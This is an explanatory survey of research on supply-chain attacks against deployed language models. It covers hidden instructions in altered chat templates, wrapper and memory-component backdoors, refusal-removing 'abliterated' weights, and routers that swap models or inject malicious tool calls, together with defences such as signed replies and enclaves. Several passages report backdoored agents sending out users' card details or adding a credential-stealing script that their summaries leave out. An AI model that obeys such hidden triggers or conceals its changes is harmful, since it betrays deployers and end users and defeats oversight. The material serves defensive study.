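| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

In the second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link of the attacker's choice. On average, the models included it in about 90% of triggered replies when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a web page would not display, and 67% when they had to encode it. The paper's headline figure of over 80% therefore holds for two of the three versions. No model produced the link in any of the other conditions.

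These experiments used llama.cpp, a common program for running GGUF files. The researchers repeated them with three of the models on three other engines (Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising because every engine runs the template before the model.

The researchers do not describe a deployer's system prompt in either experiment. The results show that models follow the hidden instruction when no instruction at the same level contradicts it, but they do not establish that it would override a system prompt forbidding outside links.

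### Shopping and coding agents

The attack can do more damage when the model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues ran Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, with an altered Qwen3-14B file and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The attack was triggered when a checkout form appeared, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then filled in the form and completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials with a task that never reached the checkout.

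The researchers also tested OpenHands, a platform for software-engineering agents. A developer had the agent build a web application and then, in everyday words, asked it to get the application ready for release. The agent did the work but also added a script from the attacker's address to the page. Its summary mentioned only the legitimate changes. When someone opened the application, the script sent that person's login credentials to the researchers. The backdoor reached people who had never used the model. Five trials without the trigger phrase produced applications without the script.

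To get a larger sample, the team ran 3,868 episodes on two standard sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. About a quarter of the episodes combined the altered template with the trigger. On AgentDojo, the attacker's goal succeeded in 68.9% of triggered episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B used the attacker's tool in 83.0% of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5%, about twice its 17.2% rate with a clean template.

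Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low rate to the way it reasons before acting, and do not count it as a safety feature. In most of the failed attacks, the model focused on the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning. They also found that whenever the attack succeeded on AgentDojo, the model's written reasoning explicitly referred to the hidden instruction. A deployer that stores and checks this reasoning might notice the attack.

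Defences against prompt injection barely helped. Marking outside text with special delimiters had no measurable effect on AgentDojo. On Agent Security Bench, two similar measures left Mistral-8B's rate at 78.7% and 82.0%. A third, which warned the model in its prompt against injected instructions, reduced the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. All these defences target hostile text in tool results or other input, whereas the altered template delivers its text as a system message.

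### Obedience to the system message

Training a model to follow its deployer's instructions can also make this attack more effective, because an altered template gives the repackager's text the authority of a system message. Fogel and colleagues report that models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to attack, though they do not claim to have proved a causal link.

The accuracy figures give some support to this idea. Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, accuracy under attack fell as model size increased. But larger models may also be better at inventing convincing false answers, which is what they were instructed to do. And Qwen3-4B, from a newer generation than Qwen2.5, kept two thirds of its answers correct, so better models are not always more vulnerable.

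An honest party that controls the template can use it to enforce safety rules, because users cannot edit it. The researchers wrote templates that strip fake role markers out of the user's text and label that text as untrusted. They tested one model from each family on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The hardened template and a safety-oriented system prompt together raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 12.5% over the unprotected models, but this figure doesn't isolate the template's contribution. No model refused a harmless request. The method protects only against users, since a repackager can replace the hardened template.

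### The hub's scans and the vendors' replies

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face to see whether its security checks would catch them. The hub scans every upload for known malware and for code that could run when someone opens the file, and also uses scanners from the security companies ProtectAI and JFrog. The researchers published the result for one file, an altered Phi-4 model, which passed the scans without a warning. They then removed their files from the hub.

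The scanners worked as designed, but they look for files that attack the computer, and an altered template attacks only the model. It uses the same conditions and text insertion as a normal template. An earlier security fix doesn't help for the same reason. In 2024, a researcher found that templates could run arbitrary code in llama-cpp-python, a widely used software library. Its maintainers released a patch, but a fully patched system will still pass a hidden instruction to the model.

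The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company concluded that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate change but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied the day it received the report, saying that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the 2026 paper appeared.

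A hub could do more with modest effort. The researchers propose a scanner that flags any template that checks the user's words for a specific string and then adds text to the system message. They believe it would have caught both of their altered files, but concede that an attacker who expects such a scanner can disguise the condition. A hub could also review every distinct template once, and hold back uploads with an unfamiliar template until someone has looked at it. This seems feasible because in April 2026 the hub's GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, or about one for every 575 files.

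Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the problem. Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, which sells products for securing AI systems, and their co-authors work for Fujitsu. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* says the company first demonstrated the attack on a single model, and that Fujitsu's Omer Hofman joined after a 2025 security conference to help test whether it worked more widely. Fujitsu was therefore a partner rather than an outside reviewer. But the team released its code and raw results, and replacing a template is simple enough for others to repeat. The researchers made all the altered files in the study themselves, so it shows how well the attack works but not how often anyone uses it.

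### Wrapper scripts and settings files

A repackager can also change a model's reply after the model generates it. Many published models come with a wrapper, a script that builds the prompt, sends it to the model and formats the reply. The wrapper reads its options from a separate settings file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split a backdoor between these two files so that someone who inspected only one would find little wrong with it.

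The wrapper W contains an innocent-looking piece of text c, and the settings file contains two codes, a and b. Let H be a function that computes a digital fingerprint, and Hₖ a version of it that also requires a secret key k. The wrapper changes the model's reply only if

Hₖ(c) = a and H(W) = b.

The second condition switches the backdoor off if anyone edits the wrapper's logic. Changes to spacing or comments don't switch it off, because the wrapper ignores them when it computes the fingerprint. An engineer who adds a few lines of code to investigate a strange reply would therefore switch off the backdoor that caused it.

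The choice of model hardly matters, since the model plays no part in this. Arif and colleagues tested 15 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, and the two conditions worked as designed every time. The added text was visible in 91% to 100% of final replies from the five main models. The payloads were harmless. Banners and disclaimers appeared in every reply, while an attempt to reorder recommendations worked in only 17% of cases, mostly because few replies contained a list. For the tutor, the equivalent would be a sponsor's textbook at the top of every reading list, even though the deployer forbids advertising and the model followed that instruction.

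With defences in place, the added text still appeared in 68% to 82% of replies. Even this modest improvement is doubtful, because the attack's success rate also fell by 12 to 23 percentage points when the defence was a signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or the settings. A signature can't affect files it doesn't cover, so some of the decline must come from how the test software displayed and read the replies. A signature over the whole package blocks the attack completely.

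The attack is also less practical than an altered template because the wrapper needs the secret key, which is in neither file, on the deployer's machine at activation. An outsider would also have to get the key into the deployer's configuration. Someone with that much access, or a contractor who installs the whole system, would often have simpler ways to change the replies.

Some model formats also store the list of calculations that the software performs using the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) inserted an extra step into that list to bypass the model's safeguards. A deployer that checked only the weights would miss this change too.

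### Adapters and uncensored models

Many deployers download files made to change a model, so an attacker can easily disguise a malicious file as a normal one. Adapters take few resources to make, are easy to share, and don't alter the base model's file. A deployer can therefore confirm that its base model is genuine and still run a backdoor. If a repackager merges the adapter into the weights before publishing, the deployer receives a single file and may not know that an adapter was used.

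"Abliterated" models are a popular example of edited weights. Their makers find the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request and remove it, so that the model answers almost anything. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes research in which the security company ProjectDiscovery calls abliteration the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their name, some with millions of downloads. Individuals uploaded most of them.

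A deployer that compares one of these models with its original should expect to find a difference, and cannot tell from finding one whether the maker did anything besides remove the refusals.

### BadEngram and memory components

An attacker may need to change only a tiny part of a model. Some recent models have a separate memory, which Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced under the name Engram. Instead of computing everything anew, the model uses the last few tokens to look up a stored list of numbers, e. It then computes a gate α, between 0 and 1, that depends on how well e fits the context, and adds roughly

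αWe

to its internal state, where W is a learned matrix. The same few tokens always retrieve the same entries, which makes the memory efficient and also gives a trigger a dependable effect.

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers as the template study, attacks this component by training the memory to respond to a trigger and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The first test used a toy model of 14.2 million parameters that had to choose one of five tools. It chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time on similar inputs without it. Replacing the retrieved values with clean ones cut the success rate to 0.15%, and closing the gates cut it to 0.32%, which shows that the backdoor works through the memory.

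They then moved to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model released in August 2026 with a related kind of memory. They left its large lookup table alone and changed only the parts that process the retrieved values, which make up 0.019% of the parameters. The aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests from two public test sets, each phrased as a jailbreak:

| Model and input | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
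|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The researchers trained a separate version for each test set, but the AdvBench version also complied with 45.0% of the HarmBench requests. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference few deployers would notice.

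This shows that a very small change can plant a working backdoor in a large, current model, although the trigger failed about half the time on HarmBench. It is weaker evidence of a threat to deployers' instructions, because the backdoor removed the provider's safety training and the experiments did not include a system prompt such as the tutor's topic limit. There is no obvious reason an attacker couldn't use the method to train the memory to ignore such a limit, but that would need testing.

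Pillar's press release, *Pillar Security Discovers ‘BadEngram’* (IT Business Net, 2026), describes the attack as difficult to detect. That is true when testing the model's replies, but comparing the files can reveal the change. The researchers wrote a program that checks a model against a list of fingerprints signed by its publisher, and it accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. The check has to cover every part of the memory, because this attack left the lookup table unchanged. It also has to cover memory files that come separately from the main model, because an attacker could replace them without changing anything else.

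### Comparing files with the provider's originals

Comparing templates is easy and works well. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and displays every line that differs. But they consider the method impractical at scale, because many organisations edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own system prompt, and a simple comparison would flag all of these edits. This is a serious problem for a hub with millions of files, but much less so for a deployer with one model, because an engineer can read the changed lines in a few minutes.

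A deployer can often use the provider's original template instead of the copy inside a GGUF file. llama.cpp can load a template from a separate file when the server starts, and the copy inside the GGUF file then has no effect. The researchers loaded their altered template this way in the shopping experiment.

Other parts of a download are harder to compare:

| What the deployer downloads | What a comparison can settle |
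|---|---|
| Chat template, wrapper or settings | Every change is visible, but a person must judge whether it is harmless |
| Weights at full precision | A matching fingerprint rules out any change since the provider published them |
| Weights that a repackager has compressed | The fingerprint never matches, because compression changes the numbers |
| Adapter, fine-tuned or abliterated model | No original exists for the part that its maker changed |

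Compressed weights are the most difficult case because they are what most people run. Pillar advises extra care with models that someone has converted or repackaged, but the provider may not have published fingerprints for those files. The surest remedy is to download the provider's full-precision weights and compress them in-house, which removes the repackager from the chain but briefly requires a larger machine.

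Comparing a copy with the original also works only if the original is trustworthy. If the provider planted the backdoor, as in SHIP, or an intruder altered the model before the provider signed it, the deployer's copy can match the original and still contain the backdoor.

A file that was clean when downloaded can also change later. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in one way of connecting NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to a model on a Windows computer. Ollama, the program that ran the model, accepted commands without a login, so a malicious web page could have planted lasting instructions in the model. A deployer that checked its files only when it downloaded them would have missed the change, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison each time the server starts.

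## API routers and resellers that alter requests or replies

A deployer that has checked every file of its model can still lose control of its service if another company carries the messages. API routers are popular because they offer one key for many models, lower prices, and access from countries that a provider doesn't serve. Suppose the mathematics tutor uses one. A request then travels like this:

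1. The tutor's software encrypts the system prompt and the student's question and sends them to the router.
2. The router decrypts them, and the first encrypted connection ends here.
3. The router opens a second encrypted connection, to the provider, and forwards the request.
4. The reply returns the same way, so the router also holds it in plain text before encrypting it again for the tutor.

Encryption protects both connections from outsiders, but the router is a legitimate endpoint of each. A request may also pass through more than one router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which reaches the model's host through the commercial router OpenRouter. Each of these companies can read and change every message, but only the reseller appears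 in the developer's settings.

Let q be the deployer's request and M the model it ordered. An honest router delivers the reply M(q). A dishonest one can deliver

r′ = g(M′(f(q))),

where f changes the request, M′ is a different model, and g changes the reply.

Of these three changes, only f can be prompt injection, because only f gives the model new text to follow. If the router changes the reply instead, the model has followed the deployer's instructions, but the tutor's software displays text the model didn't write. Training the model can't prevent this, because the change happens after the model has answered. Training also does little against text added to the system prompt, just as it does little against an altered chat template.

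### Changes to the system prompt

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Li, Guo and Cai (2025) measured how much damage an attacker can do by editing the system prompt, for example after intercepting traffic. They tested three kinds of addition: an instruction that contradicts the task, worked examples with wrong answers, and worked examples whose faulty reasoning leads to wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of 500 mathematics problems that each model then solved.

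| Model | Original prompt | Contradictory instruction | Wrong examples | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 93.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, reasoning off | 89.6 | 25.2 | 39.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.4 | 37.4 | 40.6 | 39.2 |

The models that reason before answering lost almost all their accuracy, perhaps because they follow the planted logic more closely. Repeating the task in every user message did not effectively stop the attack. The attack had less effect in ongoing conversations, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because the earlier exchanges dilute the poisoned prompt.

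These results show that the system prompt strongly affects a model's output, but they are a poor guide to what a router would do. The experiments used prompts that were edited directly, without a router, and a tutor that got 99% of its answers wrong would not stay in use for long. A router's owner would gain more from a small change, such as making the tutor regularly recommend one publisher. The formal definition of the attack doesn't distinguish between such a small change and outright sabotage. It counts an edited prompt s′ as poisoned if the model's output for s′ differs from its output for the original s on every message in some set, so even a harmless change of wording could qualify.

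Evidence that real routers add instructions is indirect. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It compared the input token counts that the routers and the official services reported for identical requests. For one question to Astra, the official count was 36 tokens, while three routers reported 4,416 to 4,418. Of those, 4,224 were marked as cached, meaning that the system had already processed the same text in an earlier request. A hidden system prompt sent with every request would produce this pattern, but so would a router that inflated its counts.

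Five of the 20 routers reported surpluses of between 4,200 and about 60,000 tokens. The largest came from a router that seems to wrap each request in the long instructions of a coding tool. Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances at only one of the five, which billed its customers for the extra tokens. Any deployer with an official account can compare a router's token counts with the official ones for a few cents. This comparison won't show what the extra text is, and a router that controls the count can hide an addition by reporting fewer tokens.

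### Substituted models

A router can also leave the request unchanged but send it to a cheaper model than the one requested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that this was widespread among the unofficial services it audited. One service sold GPT-5 but returned replies that matched GLM-4-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters. Another sold GPT-4o-mini but returned replies that matched Qwen2.5-7B. The substitution can make the answers worse and also weaken the deployer's system prompt, since models differ greatly in how well they follow system prompts.

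Auditors look for substituted models by comparing a router's answers with those of the official service. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model has its own pattern of right and wrong answers. The method caught all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. But with only 16 checks, a method with a false alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

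Wu and colleagues built on this method. They asked each model 25 questions, five times each, through each router and through the official service. Seven of the ten routers that undercut the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is suggestive at best. In the worst case, Claude Opus 5 answered every question correctly through the official service and 40.9% correctly through one router.

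When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine suspicious routers still looked suspicious, three no longer did, and two others now did. One of those two charged the official price. Its Astra answers had matched the official ones in the first round, but its accuracy was now about 25 percentage points lower. Some of its replies stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other replies to the same question were correct. The router may have begun sending part of its traffic to an older model, which would explain these results.

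Partial substitution of this kind saves money and is hard to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) defines ρ as the probability that any given request goes to the substitute. Wu and colleagues simulated several values of ρ by mixing genuine replies with those of cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 stood in for Astra, their test detected the substitution in 47.1% of simulations at ρ = 0.1 and in all of them at ρ = 0.25. GPT-6 Luna, a closer relative of Astra, was much harder to detect. The test never detected it at ρ = 0.1, and did so in only 4.0% of simulations at ρ = 0.25 and 77.7% at ρ = 0.5. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions partly for their ability to expose these same substitutes.

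A suspicious result does not prove model substitution. *API-TAIL* lists legitimate reasons why two services running the same model can answer differently, including default system prompts, settings that control randomness, and the software that runs the model. One router in the second round looked suspicious only because it refused harmless questions.

A clean audit result also does not prove that the model is genuine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, the pattern of answers that auditors look for. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a substitute that takes over mid-conversation can also inherit the fingerprint of the model it replaces, because it continues from text that the first model wrote. An audit made up of standalone questions would not detect such a switch.

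### Malicious code in replies

The best evidence that routers tamper with replies comes from Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call it returned, and recorded the results. The traffic included planted credentials, which alert their owner when somebody uses them.

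| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Later work sometimes gives the number of routers that abused credentials as 18, probably by adding the last two rows.

Most tests would miss both triggers. One router attacked only after the first 50 requests, so a deployer that sent 40 test requests through it would have found nothing. The other attacked only when the project was written in Rust or Go and the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Both are backdoors in the sense used for models, but they required no training, because a router can check a condition in a few lines of ordinary code.

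The counts are minimums for the routers tested. Liu and colleagues counted an injection only if the router rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled, and a stolen credential only if someone later used it. They would not have counted a router that secretly stored every system prompt and password but never used them.

An honest operator can also pass traffic to a dishonest one without knowing it. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other operators soon began sending their customers' traffic through them. This traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval, so whoever controlled the decoy could have taken over the user's machine with a single altered reply.

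### Commodity and commercial routers

Nine of the 428 routers in the study (2.1%) injected code, but the sample does not represent all routers. Most of it came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers ran one of two open-source programs. The study did not test OpenRouter, the large cloud companies, or private services for businesses, which may well behave better because they have contracts and reputations to protect. The figure also counts every router equally, regardless of how much traffic it carries. The study proves that the attack happens and that buyers in the market it sampled should expect it.

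The study also can't show whether paid routers are safer. Even if the 28 paid routers had been a random sample, finding one bad router among them would be consistent with anywhere from 0.1% to 18% of all paid routers being bad.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies from their 20 routers, which had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal. The two results are compatible, because if 2.1% of routers injected code, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests with no credentials in them and executed nothing, so they would probably not have triggered an attack that activates only for an unsupervised agent. Four routers did return tool calls although the request had disabled tools. The calls were harmless, most came from one router, and none appeared in the second round, so careless translation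 between message formats is a plausible explanation.

A deployer can avoid API routers and resellers by running its own gateway, but it then has to protect the gateway's software. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A separate flaw in LiteLLM, fixed that August, let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

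### Agents that carry out altered replies

Liu and colleagues showed that some routers tamper with replies, and two later studies examined what happens after the tampering. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a reply into the text that a person reads and the structured tool call that the agent executes. The study's test router replaced the tool call with its own, then sent the altered reply back to the same model, at the user's expense, to reword the text so that it matched the new call.

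Luo and colleagues tried this with five models on real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. The altered fix was meant to repair the bug and also open a security hole. It left the software insecure in 69.0% of about 60 cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering. Only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed the public tests, so they overstate the result when they describe the 69.0% as cases in which the tests still passed. The evidence was clearer on a larger set of programming exercises, where 62.4% of the altered solutions passed their tests, close to the 65.4% without tampering, and 99.7% of those that passed contained the attacker's change.

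Such tampering can sometimes be detected afterwards, although Luo and colleagues write that it cannot. In their own data, a statistical comparison between the router's replies and the model's normal output raised an alarm in 54.2% of the runs with reworded text, at a setting that should give false alarms about 5% of the time. But a deployer would need many replies to make that comparison, and by then the agent would have executed the altered calls.

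Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether more careful tampering is harder to stop. They defined four levels:

1. The router discards the model's reply and sends only a malicious tool call.
2. It keeps the reply and adds the malicious call at the end.
3. It adds the call and has a language model rewrite the explanation to fit.
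4. It generates a new reply word by word, blending the probabilities that the model assigns with and without the attacker's instruction.

At the fourth level, if p₀ is the model's normal distribution over the next token and p₁ its distribution when told to include the malicious call, the router draws each token from

α p₁ + (1 − α) p₀, with α between 0 and 1.

A reader can't see where the addition joins the original. A router would normally have to run the model itself to do this, since it needs the probabilities for every token.

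Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode executed the malicious call every time, at all four levels of subtlety, in 1,200 runs per combination. Stricter built-in settings did not prevent this. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the router's call never passes through the model. Some agents ask a second model to review risky commands, but that request also goes through the router.

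Fu and colleagues used only three programming tasks and left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each action. An attentive user could refuse an odd command in that mode, but might have no other warning. When the researchers compared four models inside Claude Code, the malicious call lowered the share of tasks completed by about 1 percentage point with two models and 7 with the other two.

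### Checks the deployer can run

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a deployer can install without anyone's help. A policy gate blocks commands that download from addresses, or install packages, outside an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log records every request and reply for later investigation. On test data that the researchers generated themselves, the results were as follows:

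| Defence | Malicious command | Swapped package name | Attack behind a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Prevents nothing | Prevents nothing | Prevents nothing | None |

If a router altered one tool call in 1,000, screening would flag about 75 harmless calls for every malicious one it caught. When set to flag only 1% of harmless calls, screening caught 43.5% of the malicious commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

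The gate got a perfect score because every attack in the test used an unapproved address or package. When an attacker who knew about the gate placed the malicious file at an approved address, every attack got through. Fu and colleagues tested a similar list against a wider range of attacks, including faulty code written straight into the project, which involves no address or package. They also had four models review each call, and contacted these reviewers directly so the router could not interfere. The ranges in this table cover the four levels of tampering.

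| Defence | Malicious calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

So these checks stop roughly a third to two thirds of attacks. All of them judge whether a tool call looks dangerous, because the deployer doesn't have the original call to compare it with. They also don't protect a service without tools, such as the tutor, because there is no command to block if a router changes an answer from 6x + 2 to 6x − 2.

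### Signed replies

A provider could sign its replies so that clients can detect changes made along the way. Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model's name, the tool call and a random number chosen by the client, much as mail servers sign e-mail. In April 2026 they knew of no major provider that offered such a signature.

Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c. Honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, which would break a signature over the exact text, so sign-c first reduces the reply to a standard form κ that contains only the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. The provider then signs

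b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))),

where s and t identify the session and the turn, q is the request, c is the part of the reply that the agent executes, and H computes a digital fingerprint. A small program on the client's side recalculates b and rejects the reply if it differs. Removing the signature doesn't help the router, because the program knows in advance that this provider signs everything. In the researchers' tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no honest one, and added 0.0167% to the response time.

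The signature doesn't cover the text that people read. This is reasonable for a coding agent, but it means that sign-c would accept the altered answer from the mathematics tutor. Luo and colleagues note that the standard form can be extended to text, though it would then have to tolerate every harmless change that routers make to the text. A signature also doesn't stop a router from reading the system prompt, and sign-c needs a separate layer of encryption to prevent that. A deployer can't introduce signing or encryption without the provider.

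Some changes are part of the service the deployer pays for, such as removing personal data or converting one provider's format to another's. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of what the router received, what it sent on, and each change it declared. The deployer could then accept the changes it had agreed to and reject any others.

### A router sealed in hardware

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, present a router that needs no help from the provider. Their design, AEGIS, moves the part that handles plain text into an enclave, a region of a processor that the machine's own operator can't read or modify. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program the enclave is running. It works in five steps:

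1. The operator publishes the program's source code and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program itself, and checks that the fingerprint matches.
3. At each new connection, the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the running program and of the key that encrypts the connection.
4. A helper program on the client's machine checks the statement, and sends nothing if it is wrong.
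5. The enclave decrypts the request, forwards it unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, returns the reply unchanged, and tells the operator only how many tokens to bill.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because a client that checked the router after sending its request would already have revealed the contents. Unlike sign-c, AEGIS protects every byte in both directions, including the tutor's system prompt and its written answers. The fixed list also prevents the operator from diverting requests to an unapproved host that runs a cheaper model.

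Xie and colleagues replayed the kinds of attack Liu and colleagues had described. All of them worked on an ordinary router, but none worked on AEGIS. In tests with a local stand-in for the provider and a modified version of the program, the enclave added about 6 milliseconds per request. Even several times that delay would be hard to notice, because a model takes seconds to answer.

The deployer still has to trust Amazon's hardware and signatures, because the prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The design does not cover attacks that extract secrets by physical measurement or by observing how the processor behaves. Attestation shows which program is running, but the deployer has to review that program to judge whether it is trustworthy. The program is short, at 851 lines, and when the researchers planted ten faults in it, one coding agent found all ten and another missed two.

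The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, choose which account pays for them, and refuse service. A program that forwards everything unchanged also can't translate between providers' formats, a feature that attracts many customers to routers. And AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest, because it can show that the tutor's instructions reached the provider intact but not what the provider's servers did with them.

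## Overrides by providers that run their own models

Suppose the mathematics tutor uses a closed model, and its instructions reach the provider's servers unaltered. The provider can still override them without a backdoor, because it runs the software that turns each request into a reply, and the deployer sees only the reply.

### Five ways to change a reply

The details vary between providers, but a hosted model might handle the tutor's request like this:

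1. A classifier reads the request and may stop it or mark it for special treatment.
2. The server chooses which model will answer.
3. It adds any instructions of the provider's own and formats everything as a single text.
4. The model computes the reply, sometimes with changes to its activations or weights.
5. A classifier reads the reply as the model produces it and may cut it off.

Text that the provider adds works like the hidden message in an altered chat template, and it usually outranks the deployer's instructions. A deployer can look for added text by comparing the number of input tokens on its bill with the number it sent. Wu and colleagues used this method on routers, where they could check each router's count against the official one. A provider that runs its own model produces the only count, and it can leave the added text out of that count.

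Deployers can notice classifiers more easily if the provider reports when a classifier intervenes. Anthropic's 2025 documentation describes a stop code that the company's service returns, without an explanation, when a classifier halts a reply partway. The deployer pays for the tokens already produced and has to write its own message to the user. It must also remove or change the refused message before continuing, or the refusals go on. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text without the code. A deployer that logs the codes can therefore tell how often classifiers halt replies, but not why.

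The provider can also send a request to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told users each time. One user, commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was still so good that the user would not have known about the switch without the notice.

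Steering changes the model's activations while it runs. Engineers first find a direction v in the activations that corresponds to some trait, often by comparing texts that have the trait with texts that lack it. At a chosen layer, the server then replaces the activation h with

h + αv,

where α sets the strength and can be negative. The makers of abliterated models use a similar direction to remove refusals permanently, whereas a provider can apply one to a single request. The token count and the model's name stay the same.

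Finally, the provider can change the weights, either for everyone or for selected requests. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. The server can apply the adapter to one request and not to the next.

A deployer's chance of noticing any of this depends mostly on whether the change affects every request. If it does, the deployer can run the same test questions each week and compare scores. Suppose the tutor normally solves 80% of its test problems and an update lowers that to 70%. With about 290 problems per round, the deployer would detect the drop four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

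If the provider intervenes only when a classifier flags a request, the weekly test will miss the intervention unless the classifier flags some of the test questions. The deployer could write pairs of tasks that require the same work but state different purposes, and check whether the answers differ in quality. A difference would be hard to interpret, because the wording alone might affect an unaltered model. If the provider has treated flagged requests differently since the model's release, the deployer also has no results from before the intervention for comparison.

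### Layers of hidden instructions

Added text can have effects that nobody intended. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) describes how system prompts accumulate in a hosted service. The provider writes the base prompt, then deployers and third-party developers add their own instructions without seeing each other's, and end users can't see any of these layers.

One study gave six commercial models the same information about a person's demographic group, once in the system prompt and once in the user's message, for 50 groups. Where the information appeared changed how the models described people and what they decided about them.

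So a provider's sentence can affect the tutor even if it contradicts nothing in the tutor's instructions. If the provider added a remark about the likely age of users, the tutor might explain calculus differently to adults. Neumann and colleagues compared two positions for the same text, but they did not measure the effect of combining a provider's hidden prompt with a deployer's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that the effect of placement even reverses between models, so a deployer can't assume that a result from one model holds for another.

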